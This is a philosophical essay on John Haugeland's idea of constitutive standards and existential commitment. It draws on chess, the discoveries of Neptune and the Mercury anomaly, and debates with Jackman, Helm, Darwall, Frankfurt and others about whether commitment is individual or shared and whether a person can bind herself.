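Suppose Anna looks away while her opponent, Ben, makes his move. She remembers a white rook in the corner, on a1. When she looks back, the corner is empty and the same piece is on d4, three squares away along the diagonal.

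Anna has found out that the piece was a rook, that it was on a1, and that one move later it was on d4. These findings conflict only because a rook cannot get from a1 to d4 in one move. Ben's hand could easily have carried a piece of wood from one square to the other. Haugeland describes a test as a confrontation between at least two uses of mundane skills and at least one use of a constitutive skill. Anna used her mundane skills to make the three findings and her constitutive skill to recognize that they cannot all be right.

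She looks again. The set is ornate, and the piece may be a bishop with a chipped top, in which case she has mistaken it for a rook and should learn to tell the two apart. She may also be wrong to remember the piece on a1. Or Ben may have made an illegal move, and she can ask him to take it back. If he refuses and keeps moving his rooks however he likes, she will eventually have to conclude that they are not playing chess. But as long as she treats the game as chess, she cannot let the rook move diagonally even once.

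That insistence makes it possible for Anna to be wrong. If she dropped the standard whenever it caused trouble, her three findings would never conflict, and she would have no reason to suspect that she had mistaken a bishop for a rook. Haugeland says that if people revise their skills at the first sign of trouble, "all 'testing' is a farce". The skills therefore have to be resilient. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Haugeland and Sellars, also treats resilience as a requirement of genuine rule-following, and one that philosophers often overlook.

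### What standards exclude

On an empty board, a rook in the corner can reach 14 of the other 63 squares in one move. Anna could recognise a move to any of the remaining 49 just as well. Haugeland would say that such a move is conceivable, because she has the skills to notice it if it occurred, but not possible, because the standards for rooks exclude it. He uses the term "excluded zone" for what people could recognise but the standards forbid.

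People can find out about a domain only if it has an excluded zone. If rooks could go anywhere, Anna would learn nothing about the piece by seeing it on d4. If the standards excluded only things that nobody could detect, no observation could conflict with them. The standards have to forbid many things that people would notice, and those things have to turn out not to happen. Whether they happen is a matter of fact, so a game or a science can fail.

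Outside games, suppose a walker sees what looks like a deer across a foggy field. As she gets closer, the animal looks like a cow, and it still does when she reaches the fence. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, by the philosopher Henry Jackman, uses a similar case to explain Haugeland's idea. The sightings are consistent if deer can turn into cows. Because the walker holds that they cannot, she has to reject at least one sighting, and the several sightings of a cow count against the single sighting of a deer, or "gang up on" it, as Haugeland puts it.

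The same reasoning helps with Boghossian's example of a cow that 17,000 people might take for a horse on a dark night. Their agreement does not make it a horse, because each of them is committed to the animal's being the same kind of thing at night and in the morning. If they came back in the morning and saw a cow, they would have to admit their mistake. A theory that appeals only to what people are disposed to call things has no such way to count one response against another.

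The number of findings that support a claim is not always a good guide to whether it is true. A single sighting through a good telescope may be right even if a thousand sightings through the same flawed one contradict it. Haugeland's account can allow for this, since there are standards for telescopes too, and an astronomer can test hers by pointing it at something she knows. But he cannot mean that whatever most findings support is true. At most, he has explained how any particular finding could be mistaken.

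The sceptic about plus and quus can also challenge Haugeland's account. Anna's past play fits rooks and "quooks" equally well, where quooks move like rooks until next Tuesday and like bishops afterwards. If we call what she has a skill rather than a disposition, we still have not said whether it is a skill with rooks or with quooks. So Haugeland explains error better than he explains how a standard gets its content. He shows why someone who holds things to a standard can be wrong about them, but he assumes that she holds them to a definite standard.

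Haugeland's insect-eating bird has only mundane skills. Nothing it does counts as noticing that two of its responses cannot both be right, so it cannot discover that it was wrong about a butterfly, whereas Anna can discover that she was wrong about the rook.

The excluded zone also explains why Haugeland thought a list of facts could never completely describe the world. *Two Dogmas of Rationalism*, an essay published after his death, attacks an assumption he calls positivism, that the world consists entirely of facts. Even if a perfect record of every chess game ever played showed that no rook had moved diagonally, it would not show that rooks *cannot* move diagonally. Anna relied on that impossibility when she looked at the board again.

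### Not a habit and not a membership

Standards have force only if someone insists on them. Haugeland uses the term "existential commitment" for a person's resolve to hold things, and their own understanding of those things, to constitutive standards. Crowell reports that Haugeland describes this commitment as a "resilient and resolute first-person stance" and denies that it is an obligation or a "communal status".

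Anna's commitment is more than a disposition to look again when a rook turns up in the wrong place. An electronic board that beeps at illegal moves is at least as dependable, yet Haugeland credited neither such devices nor the computers of his day with any commitment. If the board's sensor fails and it beeps at legal moves, somebody else has to notice. Anna treats a conflict as possibly her own fault, and checks her eyesight and memory as well as the pieces.

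A defender of dispositions will say that Anna just has more of them, including one to check her other dispositions, as Pettit's humanoids did. Everything she does at the board could be described this way, so Haugeland cannot make his case by pointing to her behaviour. It has to rest on what happens when she lapses. If she is tired and lets the diagonal move pass, all we can say about her dispositions is that they are a little different from what we thought. But she has also let herself down as a player, and she can hold it against herself the next morning. This is more than a disposition changing or failing to show itself, because nobody can be unfaithful to a disposition.

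Haugeland once thought that social life could explain all this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Dasein Disclosed*, a discussion of his collected writings on Heidegger, he held early on that "all constitution is institution". On this view, human beings are conformists who copy their neighbours and censure anyone who deviates. A hammer or a pawn is what it is because the community has established right and wrong ways of using it, and a person is a "unit of accountability" whom others can hold to the rules. Someone can still criticise herself, for example when her employer's expectations conflict with her family's, but she can only adjust one of her roles to fit another, because there is no higher standard by which to judge them all.

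He later reversed himself and wrote that what Heidegger calls authenticity (Haugeland preferred "ownedness") cannot be understood in social terms at all. He has a good reason, because everyone in a community could be wrong about planets, and that would be impossible if the community decided what was true of them.

The difference is in what a person risks by giving up. A member of a chess club who breaks the rules risks expulsion. But suppose Anna and Ben are alone, and both too lazy to sort out the problem with the rook. They agree to leave it on d4 and carry on. Nobody will expel them, and neither has wronged the other, but they have stopped playing chess. Haugeland says that commitment to chess is not an agreement to follow the rules "on pain of being rejected", because the player risks losing chess itself.

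Commitment can still involve other people. Anna needs an opponent, she learned the game from others, and the philosopher Bennett Helm has argued that commitments of this kind must be joint. Haugeland claims only that other people cannot do her insisting for her. If Ben is the only one who cares whether rooks move properly, he can correct Anna's moves, but she will be like the clerk with the green-ink rule, going along with a standard that someone else upholds.

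The commitment is free because nothing forces Anna to make it and no prior duty requires it; she could play draughts instead. Haugeland says its authority comes only from itself, which leads the philosopher Joseph Rouse to doubt whether it has any real authority. Yet the commitment gives her very little freedom to decide what is true. She can choose whether to play chess, but not whether the piece on d4 is a rook. Brandom made a similar distinction, but on his account someone who calls a coin copper has to answer to the metallurgists, whereas for Haugeland both she and the metallurgists have to answer to the coin itself.

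*Two Dogmas of Rationalism* also attacks "cognitivism", the assumption that the mind is nothing but the rational intellect. Haugeland thinks this distorts the importance of love, integrity and commitment, in science as well as in private life. The chess example suggests why he would group these together. Ben may know the rules better than Anna and reason about them faultlessly, yet not care whether his rooks obey them. He isn't missing any knowledge that further study would give him.

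### Neptune and Mercury

A person with this kind of commitment has to resolve conflicts among her findings without abandoning the standards that produced them. She must also be prepared to give up those standards if the conflicts persist. In chess the second responsibility hardly matters, because people designed the game and know that it works. Nobody designed the solar system, and two episodes in the history of astronomy show how hard it can be to tell which responsibility applies.

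By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its predicted position by about two arcminutes, roughly a fifteenth of the width of the full moon. Newton's laws of motion and gravity ruled this out. Alexis Bouvard had already blamed the data, discarding older sightings as unreliable when he published tables of the planet's motion in 1821. The British Astronomer Royal, George Airy, wondered whether gravity might follow a slightly different law so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's law and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle pointed the Berlin telescope where Le Verrier had told him to look and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place.

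Le Verrier then turned to Mercury, whose orbit is noticeably elliptical. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, by about 5,600 arcseconds a century as measured from the earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow wobble of the earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 of these, and the pull of the other planets for about 530. In 1859 Le Verrier announced that these causes did not explain all of the motion, and later measurements put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century. At that rate, the orbit would take over four thousand years to turn by the width of the full moon.

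Le Verrier dealt with Mercury as he had dealt with Uranus, by proposing an unseen planet, which was named Vulcan. A country doctor reported seeing a small dark spot cross the sun, and Le Verrier travelled to question him and came away convinced. Astronomers searched for Vulcan at eclipses for decades, and a few thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested adjusting Newton's law so that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. That would have accounted for Mercury's orbit, but more exact work on the moon's motion ruled it out. The excess remained unexplained until 1915, when Albert Einstein showed that general relativity predicts a shift of 43 arcseconds a century without an extra planet.

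In Haugeland's terms, the astronomers of 1846 acted well by insisting that Uranus must obey Newton's law. If they had accepted that outer planets stray a little from their predicted orbits, nobody would have looked for Neptune. Le Verrier was just as loyal to Newton in 1859, but the planet he predicted then, Vulcan, did not exist. An astronomer still hunting for Vulcan in 1930 would have been holding on to Newton's law at the expense of its purpose, which was to predict the planets' motions correctly.

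A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this part of Haugeland's view to the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. Within a working framework, scientists discover truths about particular things, such as where Neptune is. When the framework breaks down, they have to ask whether it was an appropriate way to understand those things. In "Truth and Finitude", Haugeland connects the willingness to face this question with what Heidegger calls resoluteness, which includes holding oneself free to take a resolution back.

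Haugeland offers no rule for when to give up, and the history suggests that there isn't one. In 1870 nobody could have known whether Mercury would turn out like Uranus. Astronomers never simply abandoned Newton. They lived with the 43 arcseconds for more than half a century and changed frameworks only when they had a better one. This seems reasonable, since the old framework still worked for nearly everything else, but it makes readiness to give up a framework hard to observe from outside. Two astronomers may use Newton's law for their whole careers, one because she judges that the problem with Mercury is not yet serious enough to abandon it, and the other because he would never abandon it. Haugeland has to say that only she is fully responsible, even though their published work may not show the difference.

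He extends the idea from sciences to lives. A person can discover that her whole way of living no longer makes sense, and may then have to give it up, as a scientist gives up a theory. The reviewer finds the analogy illuminating but closer to the later work of Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, than to Heidegger. Husserl thought that experience could confirm or disconfirm even our most basic values. Heidegger denied that the scientific model of truth suited art or religion, and held that nothing further grounds a person's deepest priorities. It is hard to find an equivalent of the 43 arcseconds for a priest who is losing his faith. He may be unhappy for years, but whether this counts against the priesthood or is only a trial that priests should expect depends on how he understands being a priest. An astronomer's measurements of Mercury depend much less on what she hopes astronomy will be.

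### Cats that turn out to be robots

In *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, Jackman accepts much of this, including that people can find mistakes in what they recognise only if they also firmly hold general beliefs about how things behave. But he objects to the special protection that Haugeland gives to constitutive standards. In Haugeland's account, Anna's findings can conflict with one another but never with the standard for rooks, which only shows that the findings conflict. Haugeland allows people to revise their standards, but he says that to do so is "to change the game itself".

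This is true of chess. If the world's chess players let rooks move diagonally from next year, they would not have discovered that rooks could always do so. But Jackman thinks it makes no sense for most of what we talk about. He uses an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which every cat that has ever existed turns out to be a robot. Suppose that being an animal is one of the standards for being a cat. On Haugeland's view, anyone who opened one up and found wires would have to conclude that there had never been any cats. Jackman thinks we would instead say that we had been wrong to think cats were animals. Something similar actually happened with lilies. Botanists found that the plants people call lilies do not form a single natural kind, and nobody inferred that there were no lilies.

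If Jackman is right, Haugeland's standards are true by definition. Jackman compares them to the axioms of geometry as the French mathematician Henri Poincaré understood them. On this view, the axioms define what "point" and "line" mean, so they cannot be false of points and lines, though they may be more or less useful. Haugeland warned that examples taken from games are dangerous, but Jackman suspects that Haugeland did not heed the warning.

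The objection also has awkward consequences for belief. Haugeland suggests that rationality is a constitutive standard for beliefs, so a set of states that were not rationally coherent would not be a set of beliefs. Toribio's logician Joe asserted that St. Louis was larger than London, although what he already knew ruled this out. We want to say that he had inconsistent beliefs and should have noticed. But if inconsistent beliefs are like illegal chess moves, conceivable but not strictly possible, then it seems that he did not have them, and we have nothing to criticise. Haugeland does say that we should first try to explain away an apparent lapse, and that we stop treating someone as having beliefs only if this fails. But nearly everyone's beliefs contain some contradictions that nobody can explain away. Korsgaard's more forgiving kind of constitutive standard fits this case better, because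 it allows a muddled mind to count as a mind, just as a leaky house counts as a house.

Haugeland's reply draws on the second responsibility. Poincaré thought that no experiment could force anyone to give up an axiom, because we can always adjust our physics instead. Haugeland thinks that how things turn out can make a whole framework fail. If the findings keep conflicting whatever anyone does, the framework has failed, and a responsible person will admit it. Nobody can remove the conflict by changing definitions. The 43 arcseconds did not depend on any astronomer's choice of definitions, and they would have been just as much of a problem if every astronomer in Europe had been committed to Newton's theory.

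So the charge that constitutive standards face no test at all is too strong. But Jackman anticipates this reply and answers that it shows only that a framework can be unworkable, not that it can be *mistaken*. If Newton's law was part of what it was to be a planet, then in 1915 astronomers stopped studying one set of objects and began to study another. Haugeland seems to accept this, since he defends Kuhn's remark that scientists with rival frameworks work "in different worlds". But then Einstein neither corrected anyone about Mercury nor explained what had puzzled Le Verrier, because Le Verrier's planet belonged to a different domain. Jackman draws an even stranger conclusion about Aristotle's followers. Their framework turned out not to work, so on Haugeland's view there were never any objects for them to be right or wrong about.

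It is much more natural to say that Einstein explained the motion of the same planet that Le Verrier had studied. He used the figure that Newtonian astronomers had obtained by timing Mercury's passage across the sun, which people with either theory can do. The astronomers' mundane skills survived the change of framework, and so did the objects they had identified.

Haugeland could concede that Newton's law was never a constitutive standard for planets. Perhaps the real standards were more general, such as that a planet does not jump from place to place and that its motion follows some exact law. Astronomers kept those standards after 1915 but discovered that they had been wrong about which law it was. This describes what happened better, but physicists have had to revise some very general standards too. Jackman mentions Einstein's conviction that one thing cannot act on another at a distance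 unless something passes between them, which some physicists now think they have refuted. If any standard might turn out to be false in light of the others, Haugeland has accepted Jackman's alternative, in which recognitions and standards can correct each other and neither is privileged.

"Truth and Finitude" already moves some way in this direction. In it, a scientist who abandons a framework does so out of responsibility for getting things right. That makes sense only if she is answerable to the same things before and after the change. If she is, it is hard to see why she isn't entitled to say that she used to be wrong about them.

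Jackman wants his alternative to allow that scientists may be mistaken about the standards of the "game" they are trying to understand, just as a beginner may be mistaken about chess because she has never heard of the *en passant* rule, which lets a pawn capture another that has just moved two squares past it. The beginner can check the rulebook, but there is no rulebook for planets, and Jackman does not explain in detail what makes one set of standards the correct one. Presumably it is just how planets are. That answer is sensible, but it gives anyone's commitment little role in making the standards apply.

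Jackman's version still requires people to be committed. Someone willing to believe that deer turn into cows the first time she seemed to see it happen could never find out that she had misjudged an animal in the fog. Le Verrier had to hold on to Newton's law long enough to calculate where Neptune was. But in Jackman's version, he was standing by a belief about planets that might be false, not laying down what planets had to be. He chose to stake months of calculation on Newton's law and was answerable for that choice, but he had no say in whether Mercury obeyed the law.

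## Is commitment one person's own or shared with others?

Le Verrier learned Newton's law from other people, and other astronomers checked his predictions. Haugeland nevertheless held that a commitment like Le Verrier's is each person's own, and that a community cannot make it on anyone's behalf. Some philosophers who admire Haugeland disagree, because they doubt that people can take responsibility for getting things right unless others can hold them responsible.

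### Two teachers

Suppose Ellen and Judith teach at the same school, and both return every essay within a week with a mark out of twenty. Ellen does it because that is what teachers do there. She would be embarrassed to be late, and if the school changed to letter grades, she would switch without thinking about it. Judith has noticed that her pupils look at the mark and ignore her comments, and she wonders whether marks help anyone learn to write. For now she keeps giving marks because parents rely on them, and she would defend that decision if anyone challenged it. If she came to think marks did harm, she would try to get the rule changed.

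Like the clerk with the green-ink rule, Ellen goes along with what Heidegger called *das Man*. He made this noun from the German pronoun *man*, which means "one", as in "one doesn't do that". It does not refer to a particular group or to a boss who gives orders. If Ellen asks herself how long to spend on an essay, her answer is however long one spends on an essay. Judith relies on custom too. Chalk, registers and homework had their normal uses before either woman was born, and a new teacher who had to work out the point of each couldn't get through a lesson.

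Custom does not settle everything, though. In an example of Heidegger's, a lecturer finds that the blackboard is badly placed. Its position is bad for teaching in that room, and the board's physical properties alone do not make it so. Someone who cares about teaching may notice the problem even if her colleagues have put up with it for years. Crowell concludes that neither a teacher's own habits nor the current norms of her profession determine what good teaching is. She needs some idea of what a teacher should be, which she expresses in how she teaches. Unlike writing a lesson plan, being a teacher is never finished, so she can always fail at it.

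William Blattner, another philosopher influenced by Heidegger, thinks that people make a role their own by fitting it to their particular situation and background. His essay appears in *Giving a Damn*, a 2017 collection about Haugeland that was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A teacher who grew up without books at home might feel that she has to open the school library at lunchtime, although no rule requires it. Making a role one's own can also be almost invisible. Judith hands back the same essays on the same day as Ellen, but she differs from Ellen in what she is prepared to answer for.

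### Greetings and stars

A defender of custom could say that Judith is following a different custom, perhaps one she picked up at a teacher training college. Haugeland's main argument against grounding all norms in the community is about truth. Suppose the people of a remote valley greet each other by bowing, and all believe that the stars are lamps hanging just above the mountains. If they all came to treat a nod as the proper greeting, it would be, as with waving in Brandom's example. Haugeland says the same about dance steps. In a passage that *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes, he writes that if everyone systematically took such things some other way, "then that's what they would be".

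Agreement cannot make claims about the stars correct, because a whole community can be wrong about them. If a girl in a village says the stars are lamps, she may be repeating what her elders taught her, and none of her neighbours would correct her. But the stars are trillions of miles away whatever the villagers think, so she is wrong even though she has done everything that custom requires.

People can be wrong about their own customs in a different sense. Huemer points out in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* that native speakers usually cannot state the rules of grammar they follow. Similarly, the villagers might all say that the younger person bows first when in fact the older one always does. They would be misdescribing their practice but still greeting each other properly. In recent work, Helm goes further and argues that a community can misunderstand even the social roles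 it has created. If a school treats teachers only as people who keep order, and its teachers cannot make sense of their work on those terms, their experience is evidence that the school has misunderstood the role. If Helm is right, social roles are less like greetings than Haugeland's contrast suggests.

Huemer also borrows an example of collective error from the philosopher John Dupré. In the seventeenth century an English speaker could call whales fish without anyone objecting, although whales are mammals. This example is less clear than the one about the stars, since "fish" may then have meant any animal that lives in the sea, in which case the speaker was right. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was "fish oil" under an inspection law. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that it was. A jury may be able to settle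 what a phrase means in a statute, but it can't settle facts about whales, such as whether they have lungs.

Haugeland's argument succeeds against the view that truth is just agreement, but not against Brandom's view. Brandom thinks other people help determine what a speaker's words commit her to, but he allows that a whole community can be wrong about distant galaxies. The argument also leaves open whether a person can, without other people's help, hold herself to standards for finding out about such galaxies.

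### A chess player with her own rules

Helm agrees with Haugeland that finding out about the world takes commitment. But in a chapter of the 2017 collection, Helm argues that Haugeland was wrong to treat this commitment as an individual matter, because the world people find out about is public.

As *Giving a Damn* explains, Helm imagines a chess player who invents new rules for the pieces. She moves a rook diagonally, and her opponent protests. If what a piece is depends on the standards she has committed herself to, she can reply that she has committed herself to different standards, which allow the move. In chess this would only be annoying, but an astronomer who still believed in the planet Vulcan could likewise answer his critics by saying that he practises a different astronomy. Helm concludes that scientists must be "answerable to each other", so that nobody can avoid criticism by claiming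 to live in a "science world" of his own.

Haugeland partly answers this. A player who changes the standards whenever someone objects is not committed to them, since commitment has to be resilient. And if the astronomer's own standards require planets to show up in telescopes, failing to see Vulcan counts against him whether or not he listens to anyone. The difficult case is someone who holds steadily to peculiar standards that his observations happen to satisfy. Haugeland, who accepted Kuhn's remark about scientists working in different worlds, has little to say against such a person.

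Helm's alternative is a joint commitment. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert illustrates the idea with two people out for a walk together. If one turns down a side road without a word, the other is entitled to complain, whereas a stranger who happened to be walking alongside would not be. The political philosopher Laura Valentini thinks that we can explain moral obligations to respect social norms without joint commitment, while *Social Norms and Obligation* defends the idea against her objections.

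In Helm's version, people make joint commitments largely through their emotions. Suppose a chemist discovers that a colleague has made up his measurements. By resenting this, she calls on him to feel guilty and on other chemists to be indignant. When they respond in these ways, they give one another the authority to demand honest measurements. *Communities of Respect*, a review of Helm's book of the same name, explains that the members of such a community respect its norms and respect one another as people entitled to make demands under them. So the chemist is committed to other chemists as well as to chemistry. Helm draws the strong conclusion that we can make sense of her taking responsibility for her view of the world only if others can hold her responsible for it.

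This is a realistic picture of how a science works. It also explains why the believer in Vulcan owes his critics a hearing, which Haugeland does not really explain. But a whole community could behave like the chess player. The people of the valley might tell a visiting astronomer that they have jointly committed themselves to different standards for stars, and they might hold one another to those standards with resentment and guilt. If one person cannot escape criticism this way, a village should not be able to either. Helm could reply that the villagers and the astronomer belong to a larger community, and his ultimate aim is to explain moral values through a community of all persons. But the villagers were wrong about the stars before they met the astronomer. The disagreement is real because both sides are talking about the same stars, and they do not need a joint commitment to do that.

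Apaar Kumar's review of *Giving a Damn* reports that Rebecca Kukla, writing in the same collection, also rejects Haugeland's account of commitment as too individualistic. Kukla starts from the act of pointing something out. A person who says "Lo, a rabbit!" is trying to direct someone else's attention, and Kukla thinks all assertion has an element of this. This view seems right about assertion, which normally has an audience. It is less convincing about error, because someone alone in a field can mistake a clod of earth for a rabbit, walk closer and discover her mistake without saying anything.

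### Keeping in step

Huemer combines Haugeland's idea of resilience with a social account of rules. He thinks a person who follows a rule must keep trying when she fails at first and correct her mistakes, but must also care whether she is in line with the rest of her community. His main example is language, which has no referee and keeps changing without anyone planning it. If one speaker repeatedly makes the same mistake, others treat it as her quirk, but if it catches on, it can become the rule. Speakers stay intelligible because they constantly adjust to one another, mostly without noticing. Huemer thinks this tendency to conform is part of human biology and that children rely on it long before they can consider reasons.

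Huemer uses a thought experiment to show how much a single rule depends on other practices. Anthropologists find a community that has trade, music and joint projects but no competitive games, and someone there comes across a chess set and an excellent translation of the official rulebook. Huemer doubts that the people could learn chess from it, since they would have no idea why anyone should move plastic pieces around a board. The anthropologists would first have to introduce them to the practice of trying to beat someone for fun. He is surely right that a lot has to be in place before anyone can care about chess. Anna could hardly have invented by herself the practice she relied on when she questioned the rook's move.

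But Ellen also adjusts to other people, and if rule-following required nothing more, she would be as good an example of it as Judith. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* therefore adds that a rule-follower must be able to break a rule deliberately when it does not suit the situation. Huemer returns to Haugeland's insect-eating bird, which will turn away from a harmless yellow butterfly even when starving. A person in a comparable position can ask whether the usual response is right this time.

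Huemer's two requirements can conflict. If Judith decides that marks are harming her pupils, her concern to stay in line with her colleagues will conflict with her judgement about the situation. An account of how people stay in line with each other cannot settle which should take priority. The conflict is easy to miss with language, where a mistake that everyone makes may stop being a mistake, unlike a shared mistake about the stars.

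### Arnold's foot

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks obligations arise between people who can make claims on each other. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, explains this with Darwall's example of Arnold, who is standing on Bella's foot. Arnold might move because Bella is in pain and the world would be better if she were not. That is a good reason, but it does not depend on Bella having authority over him. He might also move because she is entitled to demand it. Darwall calls such a reason "second-personal" because it depends on one person's authority to make a demand of another. He thinks moral obligations consist of second-personal reasons.

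Bella could also get Arnold off her foot by shoving him or offering him five pounds. When she makes a demand instead, she treats him as someone who can see that it is legitimate and act on it for that reason. Arnold can do this only if he can make the same demand of himself. By treating him this way, Bella also accepts that she must be able to justify her demands to him. Darwall derives a theory of morality from this mutual accountability, in which an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject.

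This isn't a problem for Haugeland, because he denies that existential commitment is an obligation. Even if Darwall is right that Anna and Ben broke no obligation when they left the rook on the wrong square, Haugeland can still say that they stopped playing chess.

Darwall's view is harder to reconcile with Crowell's, since Crowell claims that nothing truly binds people unless they can bind themselves. He objects that a person could respond very well to other people's claims and still treat them as mere custom. For example, Arnold might move his foot and apologise because that is what one does. Crowell thinks that Arnold would then be answerable to Bella without yet being responsible for what he himself counts as a reason.

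The objection is right that a person can behave well and still lack something, but Darwall's theory can accommodate this. If Arnold moves only because people generally do, he has not responded to Bella's authority in the way her demand requires. Bella is entitled to have him get off her foot whether or not he has ever made anything his own. Crowell himself holds that people owe others an account of the reasons they act on, even when nobody asks for one. He and Darwall disagree about whether making something one's own is more basic than being answerable to others, but it is hard to see what difference this would make to Arnold or Bella.

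### The painter who stopped painting

Harry Frankfurt, the American philosopher from whom Korsgaard took the term "wanton", thinks a person's commitments come from what they care about. In one of his examples, a mother decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she cannot bring herself to do it, though she has discovered no new reason and nobody is stopping her. Frankfurt calls this "volitional necessity", and thinks caring about something can bind a person's will without help from morality or other people.

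Frankfurt had earlier described the will as a hierarchy of desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that desire. *Betrayal of Love and Volitional Necessity* argues that such a hierarchy does not determine what a person wills, and suggests that Frankfurt brought in love partly to solve this problem. But it also argues that he then cannot explain how people betray what they love, however we interpret the necessity. Suppose a man informs on his brother to the secret police in return for a promotion. If loving his brother would have made this impossible, then his doing so seems to show that he no longer loved him. This loss of love would make the act less of a betrayal, when it ought to make it worse.

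Anderson (2003), in *Autonomy and the Authority of Personal Commitments*, raises a similar problem about betraying oneself. Suppose a woman who has devoted herself to painting takes a well-paid job in advertising and never paints again. She may have betrayed herself, or she may have outgrown painting. Either way she now cares about advertising, so if a commitment gets its authority from what she cares about, it is hard to say why betraying herself would be a failure and outgrowing painting only a change. Anderson thinks we have to look outside her mind, to social practices that limit which explanations make sense. An old friend may tell her that she has sold out. If she answers that she only ever painted to please her father, the friend can dispute this, but he can understand it as a reason for stopping. He could not understand it as a reason if she said she had stopped because it was a Tuesday.

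Frankfurt might reply that a woman who has betrayed herself still cares about painting underneath, and that her regret would show it. This reply works for someone who winces whenever she passes an art shop. But the more thoroughly a person betrays a commitment, the less she may regret it, and Anderson is right that Frankfurt has trouble with such cases.

Still, other people's opinions cannot be what makes her career change a betrayal. All her friends might congratulate her on the salary and be wrong about her, just as everyone in the valley was wrong about the stars. Anderson leaves some room for this, since he thinks people keep contesting the norms of their practices. His objection establishes only that the standard must not simply change with her current wishes. Other people help keep it steady, but other things may be able to as well.

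Schaab uses Darwall's idea to propose how a person could make a binding commitment alone. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that we can give ourselves reasons by a sheer act of will, for instance by committing ourselves to a career. Schaab objects that if a commitment is only an act of will, deciding not to follow the career would seem to cancel it, and nobody could fail to live up to a commitment. He suggests that the painter made a demand on herself, much as Bella made one on Arnold. She can neglect the demand without withdrawing it, just as Arnold can ignore Bella without her releasing him from her demand. So she can fail to keep her commitment even if she never told anyone about it. Joseph Rouse would question whether this kind of authority is real, but if it is, Anderson was too quick to conclude that the explanation must lie in social practices.

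### Crusoe's calendar

Daniel Defoe's Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, cuts a notch in a post for every day and later finds that he has lost a day or two in his count. He did not invent the calendar, and a man who had grown up with no other people would probably never have thought of observing Sundays, so Huemer's point about learning applies to him. But Crusoe can still get the date wrong even though nobody is there to hold him to the calendar. If he skipped a few notches out of laziness, he would also have let himself down.

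Helm can partly accommodate Crusoe, because Helm requires only that other people be *able* to hold us responsible, and any passing ship's captain could tell Crusoe the date. But this requirement is weaker than the claim that people must undertake the commitment jointly, since Crusoe keeps the calendar alone.

Company would have helped Crusoe in other ways. A companion who kept a separate tally might have caught his mistake on the day he made it, though one who shared the mistake would only have made him more confident of the wrong date. After Friday arrives, if he agrees to cut the notches at Crusoe's request and then neglects them, Crusoe can complain. He then has the kind of claim that Darwall describes, which he never had against himself in quite the same way.

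*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* describes practical commitment as involving both other people and oneself. A person who makes a choice relies on a judgement that others may challenge, and she also has to hold herself together as someone who will carry it out. Judith's colleagues can challenge her judgement by telling her that parents need marks, or by showing her evidence that pupils do read the comments. They can also make her hand the essays back on time. But if she marks only because they make her, she is in Ellen's position, and perhaps nobody in the school is asking whether the marks do any good.

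Haugeland and Helm still disagree about whether someone could be committed to a standard if nobody else had ever been able to hold her to it. Crusoe's case doesn't settle this, because he grew up in York among people who corrected him. Helm may be right that Crusoe could not have become responsible for keeping a calendar without them. But that would not mean they shared his commitment, since Crusoe alone kept count for more than twenty years on the island.

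## Can someone who binds himself also release himself?

Crusoe could have stopped cutting notches at any time, and nobody on the island would have been entitled to complain. If the undertaking was his alone, it seems he could release himself from it, and someone who can release himself whenever he likes hardly seems bound. Philosophers have pressed this objection since at least the seventeenth century. It also threatens Korsgaard's view of agency and Haugeland's view of intelligence, because both assume that people can bind themselves.

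### A vow to practise the piano

Suppose Nadia vows on New Year's Day to practise the piano for half an hour every day. On a wet Thursday in March she comes home tired and wants to watch television instead. If she had promised her teacher, she would have to practise or ring him and ask him to let her off. Since she made the vow to herself, she has nobody to ring. Three claims, each of which seems true, together imply that the vow never bound her:

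1. Whoever holds a claim on someone can waive it.
2. When a person binds herself, she is both the one who holds the claim and the one who is bound.
3. A bond that someone can cancel whenever she likes does not bind her.

If Nadia holds the claim to her own practising, and can waive any claim she holds, then she can cancel her vow whenever she likes, so it does not bind her. Anyone who believes in self-binding has to show that at least one of these premises is false.

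The American philosopher Marcus Singer gave the problem its modern form in 1959. He argued that if you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you and can release you from the duty, but that nobody can release himself from a duty. He concluded that duties to oneself are self-contradictory, and that people who say they have promised themselves something are only expressing their determination to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes the philosopher Anita Allen, who replies by asking why we should suppose that people do not mean what they say. Ordinary speech gives mixed evidence, since people often say that they owe it to themselves to take a holiday, but nobody claims to have a right against herself.

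Kantians usually reply that nobody can waive certain duties. A lender can release a debtor from his debt, but not from his duty to respect her, because she cannot stop mattering by deciding to. They think a person cannot waive her duty to respect herself either. Even if they are right, this does not show that she cannot release herself from a vow. Nadia had no duty to practise every day until she created one, so it is natural to think she can also abolish it.

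### The king who can repeal the law

Hobbes raised the problem in *Leviathan* (1651) to show that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of his own country. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, so Hobbes reasoned that he was free of it all along: "he is free, that can be free when he will." Rousseau knew the same idea as a maxim of civil law, that nobody is bound by commitments to himself. He thought citizens could still owe obedience to the sovereign people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* explains, each citizen is only a part of that people, so he is not simply obeying himself. But the people as a whole cannot owe itself anything.

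Kant believed in duties to oneself, but he saw the difficulty. If the "I" that imposes a duty is the same as the "I" that is under it, he wrote, the first could always release the second, and there would be no duty. His solution was that a person can think of herself in two ways, as a natural creature with inclinations and as a free being who gives laws. This resembles Korsgaard's distinction between the thinking self and the acting self. It explains why Nadia cannot cancel her vow just by feeling lazy, but not why she could not change the law as the one who gives it.

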